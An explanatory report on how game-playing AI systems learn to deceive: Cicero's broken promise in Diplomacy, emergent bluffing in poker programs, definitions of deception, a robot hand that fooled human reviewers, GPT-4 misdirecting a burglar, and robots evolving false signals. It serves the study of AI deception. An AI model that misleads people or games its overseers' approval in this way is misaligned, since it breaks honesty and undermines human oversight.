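# How AI systems trained on social games learn to deceive

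## The games, the training and what counts as deception

AI systems that learn to win social games, in which players hide information, negotiate or form alliances, often also learn to mislead the other players. One well-documented case is Cicero, a program that Meta's engineers intended to play honestly. In 2022 it played Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, against people. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England protection if anyone moved into those waters. Once England relied on the promise, Cicero told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Park, Goldstein and colleagues found this exchange in the transcripts of Cicero's games (*AI Deception*, 2023).

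The source of the false promise is less obvious. Cicero learned to write from the messages of human Diplomacy players, who lie, and it learned to choose moves partly by playing against itself. The rules of Diplomacy also don't bind players to their promises. Any of these could have contributed, and the same question arises for poker programs, negotiation agents and language models that play games of betrayal. To sort these cases, we need to know the rules of the games and roughly how the systems were trained, and we need a definition of deception that applies to a program.

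### The rules that matter

In Texas hold'em, the form of poker that most research programs play, each player has two cards that nobody else sees, and five more cards are dealt face up in stages. Between the stages, players bet, match a bet, or fold and give up the chips they have already put in. If everyone else folds, the last player takes the pot without showing a card. Programs do not chat at the table, so they can mislead opponents only through their bets, which put chips at risk because a bet cannot be taken back.

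Diplomacy has much less hidden information. Seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Every unit is visible, there are no dice, and only the orders are secret. Before each turn the players talk, often in private pairs, and may say whatever they like. They then all write down their moves, which take effect simultaneously. All units have equal strength, so an attacker can dislodge a defender only with more support than the defender has. That support may come from another player's units, so players need allies. But a player needs 18 of the map's 34 supply centres to win alone, and some of those will usually belong to an ally.

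Werewolf is a hidden-role game, in which some players must conceal which side they are on. A few players are werewolves, who know one another, and the rest are villagers, who do not know who the wolves are. Each night the wolves kill a villager, and each day the survivors discuss and vote to execute a suspect. The villagers win by executing every wolf, and the wolves win once the villagers no longer outnumber them. Players may claim anything during the discussion, and only the vote is binding. A wolf that admits its role when asked has little chance of winning.

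### Learning from reward, and from copies of oneself

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. Policies are usually probabilistic. For example, a poker policy might bet a hopeless hand one time in five and fold it otherwise.

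Designers usually base the reward on the game's result, such as chips won or a victory. The reward is the same whether or not the winner told the truth. If false messages raise the chance of winning, training will tend to make them more frequent, even if no designer thought of it.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opponents it tries to deceive improve along with it. In poker, a habit of bluffing wins chips against a version that folds too often, but stops winning them once the copies learn to call. If the process settles, it settles at an equilibrium, a set of policies where no player can gain by changing only their own.

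An equilibrium can contain deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) give a simple example in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. An observer sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The observer scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

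Suppose the observer attacks anyone who retreats and nobody who defends. A weak signaller then earns 2 by defending but only 1 by retreating, because it acts according to its type but is attacked. So it defends, as a strong one does. When the observer sees a defence, the signaller is strong nine times in ten, so sparing it earns the observer 0.9 on average and attacking it earns 0.1. Neither side gains by changing its own policy. Even if the observer knows all of this, it still does best to spare a signaller that defends. With these payoffs, the bluff works as long as strong signallers are more common than weak ones.

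How useful talk is in a game depends on how much the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and so is Werewolf between its two teams. Opponents in such a game have little reason to listen to each other, since a message that helped the listener would hurt the speaker. In a mixed-motive game, interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two neighbours in Diplomacy both gain from a joint attack on a third, though either might gain more by turning on the other halfway through. In these games, even cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, can be worth believing.

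Another game from Sahbane and colleagues shows the effect. A signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) that its partner has to guess, and it gets a reward when the partner guesses right. One time in ten, however, a particular wrong guess would bring the signaller a larger reward. If the signaller misreports only on those occasions, its reports are still right nine times in ten, while a blind guess is right one time in three. The partner therefore keeps following the signal, even when it is false, and the signaller gets the larger reward.

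### Two definitions of deception

Researchers in this area do not share a definition of deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that, in a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% gave no formal definition. Researchers who do define deception disagree mainly over intention.

In the version of their paper published in *Patterns* in 2024, Park and colleagues define deception without reference to intention, as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to bring about something other than the truth. The word "systematic" excludes accidents, and the clause about the truth excludes an honest inquirer who gets things wrong. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals. Whether any AI system has them is controversial, and Park and colleagues, who are concerned with risk, think it enough that the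 system regularly behaves in ways people would call deceptive in a human being. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also omits intent, borrowing the approach of researchers on animal behaviour, who face the same difficulty. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *AI Deception*, add the condition that the listener's response must actually or potentially benefit the sender. This separates deception from hallucination, where a model produces false content but gains nothing from anyone's reaction to it.

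A behavioural definition is easy to misapply. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. Anyone who reads only that transcript will conclude that the system is deceptive, although the two decisions are unrelated. Requiring a systematic pattern avoids this mistake, but one exchange with England cannot establish such a pattern. The investigator needs many transcripts to check whether falsehoods are more common when they benefit the system.

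The main intention-based definition comes from Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and colleagues in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about some proposition if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false, and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The definition explains both "believes" and "intentionally" in terms of behaviour, so applying it does not require access to a mind. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who burns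 down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were guaranteed the money, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect it. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend that loss, though he foresaw it.

A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. It defends to prevent an attack, because if the observer were certain not to attack, it would retreat and earn 3 instead of 2. The observer falsely believes that the signaller is strong, since it treats the signaller as strong and would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, since it defends whether it is strong or weak.

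By the same test, it does not believe that it is weak either. Some researchers would require more than this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", reserves the word deception for an agent that misleads another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. A program that bluffs by a fixed rule might satisfy Ward and colleagues' conditions but not this one.

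The behavioural and intention-based definitions agree about the bluff but disagree about imitation. Language models learn to predict how human text continues, and they pick up common errors from it, such as the claim that cracking one's knuckles may cause arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the model regularly produces false beliefs and was trained to match text rather than to get the facts right. But a model that only predicts text would write the same sentence even if readers were going to believe the arthritis claim anyway, because its training score never depended on how readers reacted. It does not intend to cause the reader's decision, so it is not deceiving anyone under Ward and colleagues' definition.

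A Diplomacy program that only copied human players would make false promises because people make them, and its allies would be just as misled as if it had planned the betrayal. Park and colleagues' behavioural definition would count this as deception. Ward and colleagues' would not, because the effect on the ally played no part in the choice of message. The behavioural definition is more practical for game records, since a transcript shows what a program said and did. To find out what the program would have done if the effect on the ally had been guaranteed, someone has to run it again under altered conditions. In this report, "deception" therefore means the behavioural kind unless otherwise stated, and intention is discussed where experimenters have tested for it.

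### Lies, bluffs, broken commitments and withholding

A lie is a statement that the speaker's own information or plan contradicts. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) adds that the speaker intends the listener to believe the statement, though some philosophers dispute this. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception has to succeed. Deception also doesn't require a false statement, because someone can deceive by saying something true that suggests the wrong conclusion, or without speaking at all. Counting an agent's false statements therefore measures something different from counting the players it fooled.

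A bluff is an action, such as a bet, that suggests that a player's position is stronger than it is. A poker program that bluffs by betting is not lying, because a bet is not a statement.

A broken commitment is a stated future action that the speaker does not carry out, whether or not the speaker meant it at the time. Park and colleagues distinguish a promise that was false from the start from one that the speaker later abandons. Cicero's promise to England, made after the arrangement with Germany, was both a lie and a broken commitment. If Cicero had meant the promise and turned on England a year later in the game, it would have broken a commitment without lying. The two cases can look identical from the outside, and telling them apart requires knowing what the speaker planned when making the promise. This is hard to learn from a person but sometimes possible to learn from a program that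 computes its moves before it writes.

Of these behaviours, withholding information is the least clearly deceptive. A poker player who keeps two cards face down leaves the others ignorant but doesn't give them a false belief. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes a passage in which Ellin, a philosopher, counts deliberate withholding as deception when it misleads the other person into a false conclusion. That seems right for Diplomacy, where a player who keeps quiet about a coming attack while an ally removes troops from their shared border is relying on the ally's mistake. Under the behavioural definition, this kind of silence counts as deception if it regularly produces the false belief, but keeping cards face down does not.

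One objection to applying this vocabulary to games is that the players know what they signed up for. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that two hardened negotiators who both expect misstatements do not vouch for the truth of what they say, and so do not lie when they misstate their limits. The argument has some force about blame but less about belief, since a Diplomacy player may know that promises are not binding and still move an army because they believed one.

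### What "without being explicitly trained" can mean

When a Meta team trained negotiation agents in 2017 and found them feigning interest in items they did not want, the researchers wrote that the agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design", as Park and colleagues note. Claims of this form are common, and they can mean quite different things. There are at least four ways in which people can put deception into a system:

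1. A reward for it. The training score includes a term that pays the agent for causing false beliefs in others.
2. Human examples that contain it. The agent learns by imitating people, and some of those people were lying.
3. Rules or roles that require it. A werewolf in Werewolf cannot do its job honestly.
4. An instruction or permission. Someone tells the system to deceive, or tells it that deceiving is acceptable.

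Emergent deception is what remains when all four are absent and the agent learned to deceive because it helped to win.

A reward for winning does not count as a reward for deception under the first item, even in a game where deceivers win more often. Whoever chooses poker as the training task has in effect chosen to reward bluffing, but the agent still has to discover that incentive, and how agents do so still needs to be explained. The fourth item covers only permission that someone communicates to the system. Diplomacy and poker both allow players to mislead, so if the absence of a prohibition counted as permission, no deception in either game could be called emergent.

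All four are absent in a case from outside games. Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, rewarding it for human approval. The reviewers watched through a single camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to have grasped the ball. The reviewers approved, so the training reinforced this behavior. Park and colleagues point out that this happened without the system being aware of any reviewer.

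Language models are harder to classify because their training text almost always includes examples of deception, fictional and real. Starace and colleagues describe deception by recent models in safety tests as emergent because nobody designed the models to deceive or rewarded them for it. Shkolnikov would call this "emergence misattribution". A behaviour can be new to the task and still recombine patterns from the training data or the prompt, much as a person who reads out a misleading script deceives the listener with somebody else's strategy. Shkolnikov's argument is stronger on this point, since the reasons Starace and colleagues give don't address human examples at all. The behaviour may still be harmful, and incentives may still influence when a model draws on those examples.

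Prompts can also steer a model toward deception without mentioning it. In one test, which Park and colleagues describe, the experimenter tells a language model that a burglar is after an expensive object and that the model wants to prevent the theft, then asks which of two rooms the model would point out to him. GPT-4 named the room with the cheap object 98.33% of the time. The prompt didn't tell it to lie, but it set a goal that only the misleading answer would serve, so the test is close to the fourth item.

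Several of these can apply at once. A Werewolf program that learns from logs of human games has human examples to copy and a role that requires concealment, so its lies are little evidence of what training to win does on its own. The clearest evidence comes from programs that start with a game's rules and a score and have no human play to copy, which is how the strongest poker programs learned.

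## How poker programs learn to bluff

The strongest poker programs learned to bluff without any human hands to copy. The reason is easiest to see in Kuhn poker, a game small enough to solve by hand. The mathematician Harold Kuhn published it in 1950, and researchers have since trained language models on it. The game has two players and three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which means passing without a bet, or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call, by matching it with a chip, or fold and lose the ante. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot.

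### Why a player who never bluffs loses money

Most of the decisions are easy. A player with the king should call any bet, and a player with the jack should never call, because the jack beats nothing. After a check, the second player should bet with the king, since an opponent with the queen might call. With the queen, the second player should check, because the opponent would fold the jack and call only with the king.

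The two hard decisions left are whether the second player should bluff by betting with the jack and whether the first player should call that bet with the queen.

Suppose the first player checks the queen and the second player bets. The pot now holds three chips, two antes and the bet, and calling costs one. Let q be the fraction of such bets that are bluffs. Compared with folding, calling wins 3 chips with probability q and loses 1 chip with probability 1 − q. Calling and folding are therefore equally good when 3q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/4. The first player should always fold the queen if bluffs are rarer than that, and always call if they are more common.

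Since the first player has the queen, the second player is equally likely to have the king or the jack. The second player bets every king. For a quarter of the bets to be bluffs, the second player must bet one jack for every three kings, so they should bet the jack one time in three.

The same calculation from the bluffer's side gives the calling rate. Kuhn poker has many equilibria, and in the simplest one the first player always starts by checking. If the second player has the jack and also checks, they are certain to lose the showdown. Bluffing instead risks one chip to win the two already in the pot, so it breaks even if the first player folds one time in three. The first player has the king half the time and never folds it, so they must fold the queen two times in three and call with it one time in three.

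At these rates neither player can gain by changing policy, and the second player, who has the advantage of acting last, wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the second player stops bluffing, every bet means a king, so the first player can fold the queen to every bet and the second player's profit drops to zero. If the first player also starts betting the king instead of checking it, the second player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, assuming no other change in policy. Bluffing helps the second player win more with the king, because opponents call only if the bet might be a jack. Bluffing with every jack is worse than never bluffing, because the first player then calls with every queen and the second player loses 1/6 of a chip per hand.

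### How regret turns into a bluff

A program can find these rates without anyone deriving them, usually through counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Brown and Sandholm note in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019) that every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the previous six years had used some variant of CFR.

The regret for an action is the payoff it would have brought minus the payoff the player got. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. If you play rock against paper, you lose a dollar. Paper would have tied, so your regret for it is 1, and scissors would have won, so your regret for scissors is 2. A rule called regret matching then sets the probability of each action in proportion to its positive regret, so in the next round you play scissors with probability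 2/3, paper with probability 1/3, and never rock.

Poker needs more bookkeeping because players act in turn and cannot see each other's cards. CFR keeps a running total of regret for every action in every situation, where a situation consists of a player's own card and the betting so far. The program plays both sides, and each round goes as follows:

1. In each situation, regret matching turns the totals into probabilities. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.
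2. For each action, the program computes the average payoff from always taking it in that situation, with both players' policies otherwise unchanged.
3. It subtracts the average payoff of the current policy. It then weights the difference by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to this situation. The player's own probability of getting there does not count, which is why the regret is "counterfactual".
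4. It adds the result to the total for that action.

To follow the numbers by hand, we can give the program a reduced Kuhn poker in which the first player always starts with a check and both players make the easy decisions correctly. Only the two hard ones remain. Say the first player calls with the queen with probability c. A second player who checks the jack loses 1 chip. One who bets it loses 2 against a king and gets 1 − 3c on average against a queen. Added up over the two possible opponents' cards, betting is better than checking by 1 − 3c. In the same way, if the second player bets the jack with probability b, calling with the queen is better than folding by 3b − 1. (Both figures leave out the probability of each deal, which is always the same and does not affect the policies.)

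Regret matching then produces these first nine rounds. The totals are those at the end of each round.

| Round | Bets the jack | Calls with the queen | Total regret, betting the jack | Total regret, calling with the queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | −2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | −2.00 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | −2.50 |
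| 6 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | −3.50 |
| 7 | 80% | 0% | 1.20 | −2.10 |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 1.20 | −0.10 |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 1.20 | 1.90 |

In round 1 both players play at random. The first player calls with the queen half the time, which is too often for bluffing to be profitable, so the second player stops bluffing. The second player now bets only with the king, so calling with the queen only loses chips, and by round 4 the first player always folds it. From then on, betting the jack would have earned one chip more than checking it in every round, so the total regret for betting it rises by 1 each round. That total becomes positive after round 6, when it reaches 1. The total for checking the jack is 0.25, so in round 7 the second player bets the jack with probability 1/1.25, or 80%.

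This is far too much bluffing, so the first player's regret for not calling builds up. In round 10 the first player calls with a queen about two thirds of the time, and bluffing loses money again. The policies keep swinging like this. Neller and Lanctot stress that it is the average policy over all rounds that approaches an equilibrium, not the policy in the last round. In this reduced game, the average tends towards one third for both the bluff and the call.

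For each action in each situation, the program stores a running total of regret, counted in chips, and another of the probabilities it has given the action, which it uses to compute the average policy. It doesn't record what the opponent believes about the second player's card, or whether a bet represents that card accurately. A fold by the opponent matters only for the chips it wins. The program gets no reward for causing false beliefs, no human hands to imitate and no instruction to bluff, and the rules let a player go through a whole game without bluffing. Its bluffing is therefore emergent deception in the sense defined earlier, if a bluff counts as deception at all.

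### Libratus and Pluribus

Full-size poker is too large for this calculation. Heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points. *Superhuman AI for Heads-up No-limit Poker* (2017) describes Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus, which first solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only some bet sizes. It did this by playing against itself from a random start, using a version of CFR. During a real hand, it then worked out a more detailed policy for the position it had reached.

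Other players influenced Libratus in two ways. Brown and Sandholm based most of its allowed bet sizes on those common among earlier top programs. Between sessions, the program used its human opponents' bets to decide which parts of the game to work out in more detail. It did not learn when to bluff from either source, because it computed its policies from the payoffs.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professional specialists in two-player poker, with $200,000 in prize money. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, a result with 99.98% statistical significance, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.) According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Libratus also made aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which were not part of top-level play at the time. This makes it less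 plausible that Libratus picked up its bluffs from human play.

Brown and Sandholm call bluffing "a necessary feature in any competitive poker strategy", but add that bluffing all the time would be a bad strategy. In poker, unlike in chess, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it, as the jack in Kuhn poker shows.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built in 2019 at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook (now Meta), plays six-player poker. It learned its main policy through self-play, starting from random play and using no data from human players or earlier programs. Training took eight days on a single 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. With more than two players, CFR is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium policy can lose. The developers therefore aimed to beat strong human players in practice.

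Pluribus also deals with bluffing more directly during play. Brown and Sandholm explain that if it bet only when it had the best possible hand, opponents would know to fold. So Pluribus calculates how likely it would have been to reach the current position with each hand it could hold. It works out what it would do with all of them, balancing bets with strong and weak hands, before it acts on the hand it has. An observer who knew its policy could infer the same probabilities about its cards. Unlike the program in the Kuhn example, Pluribus therefore represents something close to an opponent's beliefs, though it still has no separate category for misleading bets.

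The developers tested it in two formats and corrected the scores statistically to reduce the effect of luck:

- Five professionals and one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, with the five drawn from a pool of 13. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5 and a p-value of 0.028.
- Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. Together they lost 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.014. The copies could not gang up on them on purpose, because Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents or know who they are.

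Ferguson's own loss was not statistically significant. Facebook (2019) later added a third player in the solo format, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best at this form of the game. He lost 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.0, so his result is compatible with breaking even. The evidence that Pluribus beats professionals as a group is good, but weaker for the best of them.

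Libratus achieved superhuman performance in heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Two years later, Pluribus became the first program to do so with six players at the table. The 2023 version of the survey by Park and colleagues mistakenly credits Pluribus with the first superhuman performance in the heads-up game.

The evidence on how often poker programs bluff, and how often their bluffs succeed, is mostly individual examples, because win rates don't measure either. A video released with Carnegie Mellon University's announcement shows Pluribus making what the caption calls a "massive bluff" against professionals, who fold. Jason Les, one of the 13 professionals, fell for its bluffs repeatedly, according to a press report by Hernandez (2019). These accounts show that Pluribus bluffs people successfully, but they are weak evidence of how often, because a developer chooses which hand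 to put in a video.

The players' comments suggest that Pluribus was hard to play against because of how it mixed its actions, rather than because of any one bluff. Ferguson told Facebook that it was hard to pin Pluribus down on any kind of hand. Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions perfectly randomly, which most people cannot do consistently. Bluffing earned enough to survive self-play, unlike some other tactics. Early in training, Pluribus experimented with "limping", which means matching the big blind instead of raising or folding, but it gradually gave this up in most positions because other actions earned more.

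### Bluffing with pieces and armies

Players can also bluff in games without cards or chips. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights another piece. The higher rank usually wins, and a player who captures the opponent's flag wins the game. A player can bluff by moving a weak piece as if it were a strong one, for example by chasing an enemy piece that would beat it. The bluff works if the opponent retreats, but the player loses the weak piece if the opponent attacks, so bluffing carries a risk just as betting does.

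Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Its pieces can be arranged in over 10^33 ways, while hold'em has 1,326 possible starting hands. DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, learned the game through self-play. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), reports that DeepNash did not reach the level of the best human players. Their own program, Ataraxos, reached that level after learning from 163 million games against itself, without human examples. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

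Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos with a term that favours randomness, which they gradually weakened. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play then lost its variety and it often became easy to exploit. The term rewards varied play in general rather than deception, but it keeps alternatives, including bluffs, in use long enough for the program to learn whether they work.

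A version of Ataraxos for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, won four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. Sokota and colleagues say that good play in Barrage takes more bluffing and "sandbagging" (hiding one's strength) than good play in the classic game. It is reasonable to infer from this and the results that the program does both, but a count of its misleading moves would be better evidence.

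The evidence for AlphaStar is weaker. DeepMind built this program to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies and cannot see the whole map. Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar learned to feint, sending forces to an area as a distraction with no intention of attacking there. They cite one other work for this, but they don't describe a particular game, say how often it happened, or report any test of what the forces were for. An army that marches towards a base and turns back could be a feint, but it could also be an attack that the program abandoned when conditions changed. To tell these apart, someone would have to check whether AlphaStar sends such forces more often when the opponent can see them, or whether its main attack depends on the opponent's response.

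Even if the feints were real, their origin would be unclear. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate replays of human games, so it could have copied feints from people before it played against itself. Park and colleagues also mention that AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of active human players, but that figure measures its overall performance, not the contribution of feinting.

### Does an expected bluff deceive anyone?

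Pluribus is "focused on playing a strategy that's unpredictable," Brown said in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*. He did not describe its bluffs as attempts to fool anyone, and the article adds that the program does not treat a bluff as a lie. A serious objection to calling these bluffs deception is that if everyone at the table expects bluffs at the right rate, it is hard to say who has a false belief.

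The objection holds exactly in Kuhn poker. A first player who holds the queen and knows the equilibrium correctly believes that a bet comes from a king with probability 3/4 and from a jack with probability 1/4. The second player could announce the policy in advance and lose nothing. Over many hands, the first player has no false beliefs about how the second player bets, so the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" that Park and colleagues require for deception seems never to occur.

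But the first player has to decide about one hand at a time. Before the bet, a first player who holds the queen thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the second player has the jack. If the second player does have the jack and bets, that probability falls to 1/4, so the bet makes the first player's belief less accurate. Checking would have revealed the jack, because the second player always bets a king. The bluff therefore misrepresents this hand, and the second player regularly gains chips by bluffing this way. Even a first player who knows how often the second player bluffs can still fold the better card.

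The intention-based definition of Ward and colleagues supports this reply up to a point. A first player who folds the queen acts as if they had seen that the opponent held a king, and would have called if they had seen a jack. By the definition's behavioural test, they therefore believe the opponent has the king. But at equilibrium the same player, with the same information, calls one time in three, and the test then implies that they believe the opponent has the jack. Only the outcome of a random choice differs between the two cases. It seems more accurate to say that a bluff shifts an opponent's probabilities in the wrong direction than that it gives them a plainly false belief.

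The objection also depends on opponents being ideal. The professionals who played Pluribus did not know its policy and had to estimate from the hands they saw how often it bluffed. If Les folded too often against it, he probably had false beliefs about its bluffing frequency as well as its cards. Its play was not aimed at creating those errors, though, because it never adapted to him.

Bluffing in poker should therefore count as deception about individual hands, in a weak sense when opponents know the odds and in a stronger sense when they misjudge them. It is unusually clear evidence of how deception arises, because a reward for winning and opponents that adapted were enough to produce it in Kuhn poker, and Libratus and Pluribus also had no human bluffs to copy. It is much poorer evidence about lying, because a bet asserts nothing and puts chips at risk, whereas a negotiator can send a false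 message without risking anything and the listener may still have good reason to believe it.

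## How agents learn to mislead in signalling and negotiation

A negotiator can claim to want something whether or not it is true. Such claims are cheap talk, which differs from verifiable evidence in that the same messages are available whatever the facts are, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. Listeners have no obvious reason to heed these messages, and if they all ignored them, lying would gain nothing. An agent can therefore learn to mislead with words only if its listeners have some reason to believe them.

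### When cheap talk is worth believing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a receiver can learn from cheap talk. A sender with private information sends a message to the receiver, whose action then affects them both. The more similar the two players' preferences are, the more information the messages can carry.

Suppose a scout knows whether food lies to the north or the south, and both are equally likely. It sends the message "north" or "south" to a forager, which then picks a direction and scores 1 if it finds the food. Only the scout knows whether the patch of food is large or small. It wants the forager to find a large patch but wants to keep a small one for itself.

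| Patch | Forager goes | Scout scores | Forager scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | to the food | 1 | 1 |
| Large | the wrong way | 0 | 0 |
| Small | to the food | 0 | 1 |
| Small | the wrong way | 1 | 0 |

If every patch is large, the players have the same interests, so the scout does best to tell the truth and the forager does best to believe it.

If every patch is small, their interests are opposed. If the forager believes the messages, the scout always lies. The forager would then do better to go the opposite way, but once it does, the scout would do better to tell the truth. The only stable outcome is that the messages carry no information and the forager finds the food half the time by guessing.

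Now suppose that 70% of patches are large. The scout tells the truth about those and lies about the rest, so the forager scores 0.7 on average by believing the messages and 0.5 by guessing. The forager therefore believes them, and every lie succeeds. If the scout were always honest, the forager would score 1 and the scout only 0.7. The scout can exploit the forager's trust only while large patches are more common than small ones. If only 40% were large, a forager that believed the messages would be wrong more often than right, and talk would become useless again.

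Crawford and Sobel's own model uses a number instead of two directions, and a conflict of interest makes the sender vague. Suppose a department needs between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely. Its manager wants to grant exactly what it needs, but the department wants $10,000 more than that. If the manager believed exact figures, the department would overstate its need by $10,000. The most it can credibly report is whether its need is below or above $30,000. The manager then grants the middle of the reported range, $15,000 or $65,000. A department that needs exactly $30,000 wants $40,000, which is halfway between the two grants, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the department wanted $25,000 or more on top of its needs, the manager could not rely on even this report and would grant $50,000 whatever the department said.

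The manager ends up with less information than the department has, but no false beliefs. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) write that a rational listener interprets advice in light of the expert's bias. The scout can still deceive the forager about particular patches because the forager cannot tell when their interests conflict. A sender can also deceive a listener that has not yet worked out how the sender behaves, as is common while both are still learning.

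Even players with the same interests have to learn to communicate. If the forager ignores every message, the scout has no reason to make its messages informative, and the forager then loses nothing by ignoring them. Crawford and Sobel's result about similar preferences assumes that the players have settled on the most informative equilibrium.

### Robots that hid their food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) studied a conflict much like the scout's, using simulated robots that started with no signals. Ten robots at a time searched for food in an arena three metres square that also contained poison. The food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each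 robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see, without losing points. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others to it risked being pushed away.

A robot's behaviour was determined by thirty numbers, which set the strength of the connections between its ten inputs and its three outputs (two tracks and a blue light). The numbers started out random and did not change while a robot was foraging. Each robot's score depended on how long it spent at the food and the poison, and not on how it used its light. After each generation, the experimenters selected a fifth of the robots by score, then recombined and mutated their numbers to make the next generation. They ran each version of the experiment 20 times, each time for 500 generations with 100 colonies of ten robots.

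The experimenters made some colonies of ten identical robots and others of ten unrelated ones. They also varied how they selected robots, choosing either the best individuals or every robot in the best colonies.

Identical robots selected as colonies learned to signal honestly. In 12 of the 20 runs, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven they also avoided blue light. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197, but no colonies switched from one code to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have been misunderstood. Lights also raised scores for identical robots selected individually and for unrelated robots selected as colonies.

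In all 20 runs, unrelated robots selected individually tended to emit blue light when they were far from the food. Other robots still tended to approach blue light in 17 of the runs. These colonies scored lower than comparable colonies whose lights the experimenters had disabled, so being able to signal made the group worse off.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots evolved to approach a misleading light because the light was informative at first. Early robots lit up at random, but because they gathered at the food, more blue light came from there. Approaching blue light therefore helped robots find food, and once they did so, lighting up elsewhere drew competitors away from it.

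Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested the first part of this explanation by making unrelated robots light up at random, half the time. After nine generations, the robots were reliably attracted to blue light. In a second experiment, they let the use of the light evolve and measured how much information it gave about the food's direction, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The measure rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell sharply until generation 46 as robots stopped lighting up at the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there.

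The information carried by the light never fell to zero, however, and 11.2% of robots still lit up more than half the time they were at the food. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by revealing the food, and selection against doing so weakened. To check the role of mutation, Mitri and colleagues cut its rate a hundredfold halfway through another run. Robots then lit up at the food about a third less often, but the information did not fall significantly because more robots were at the food.

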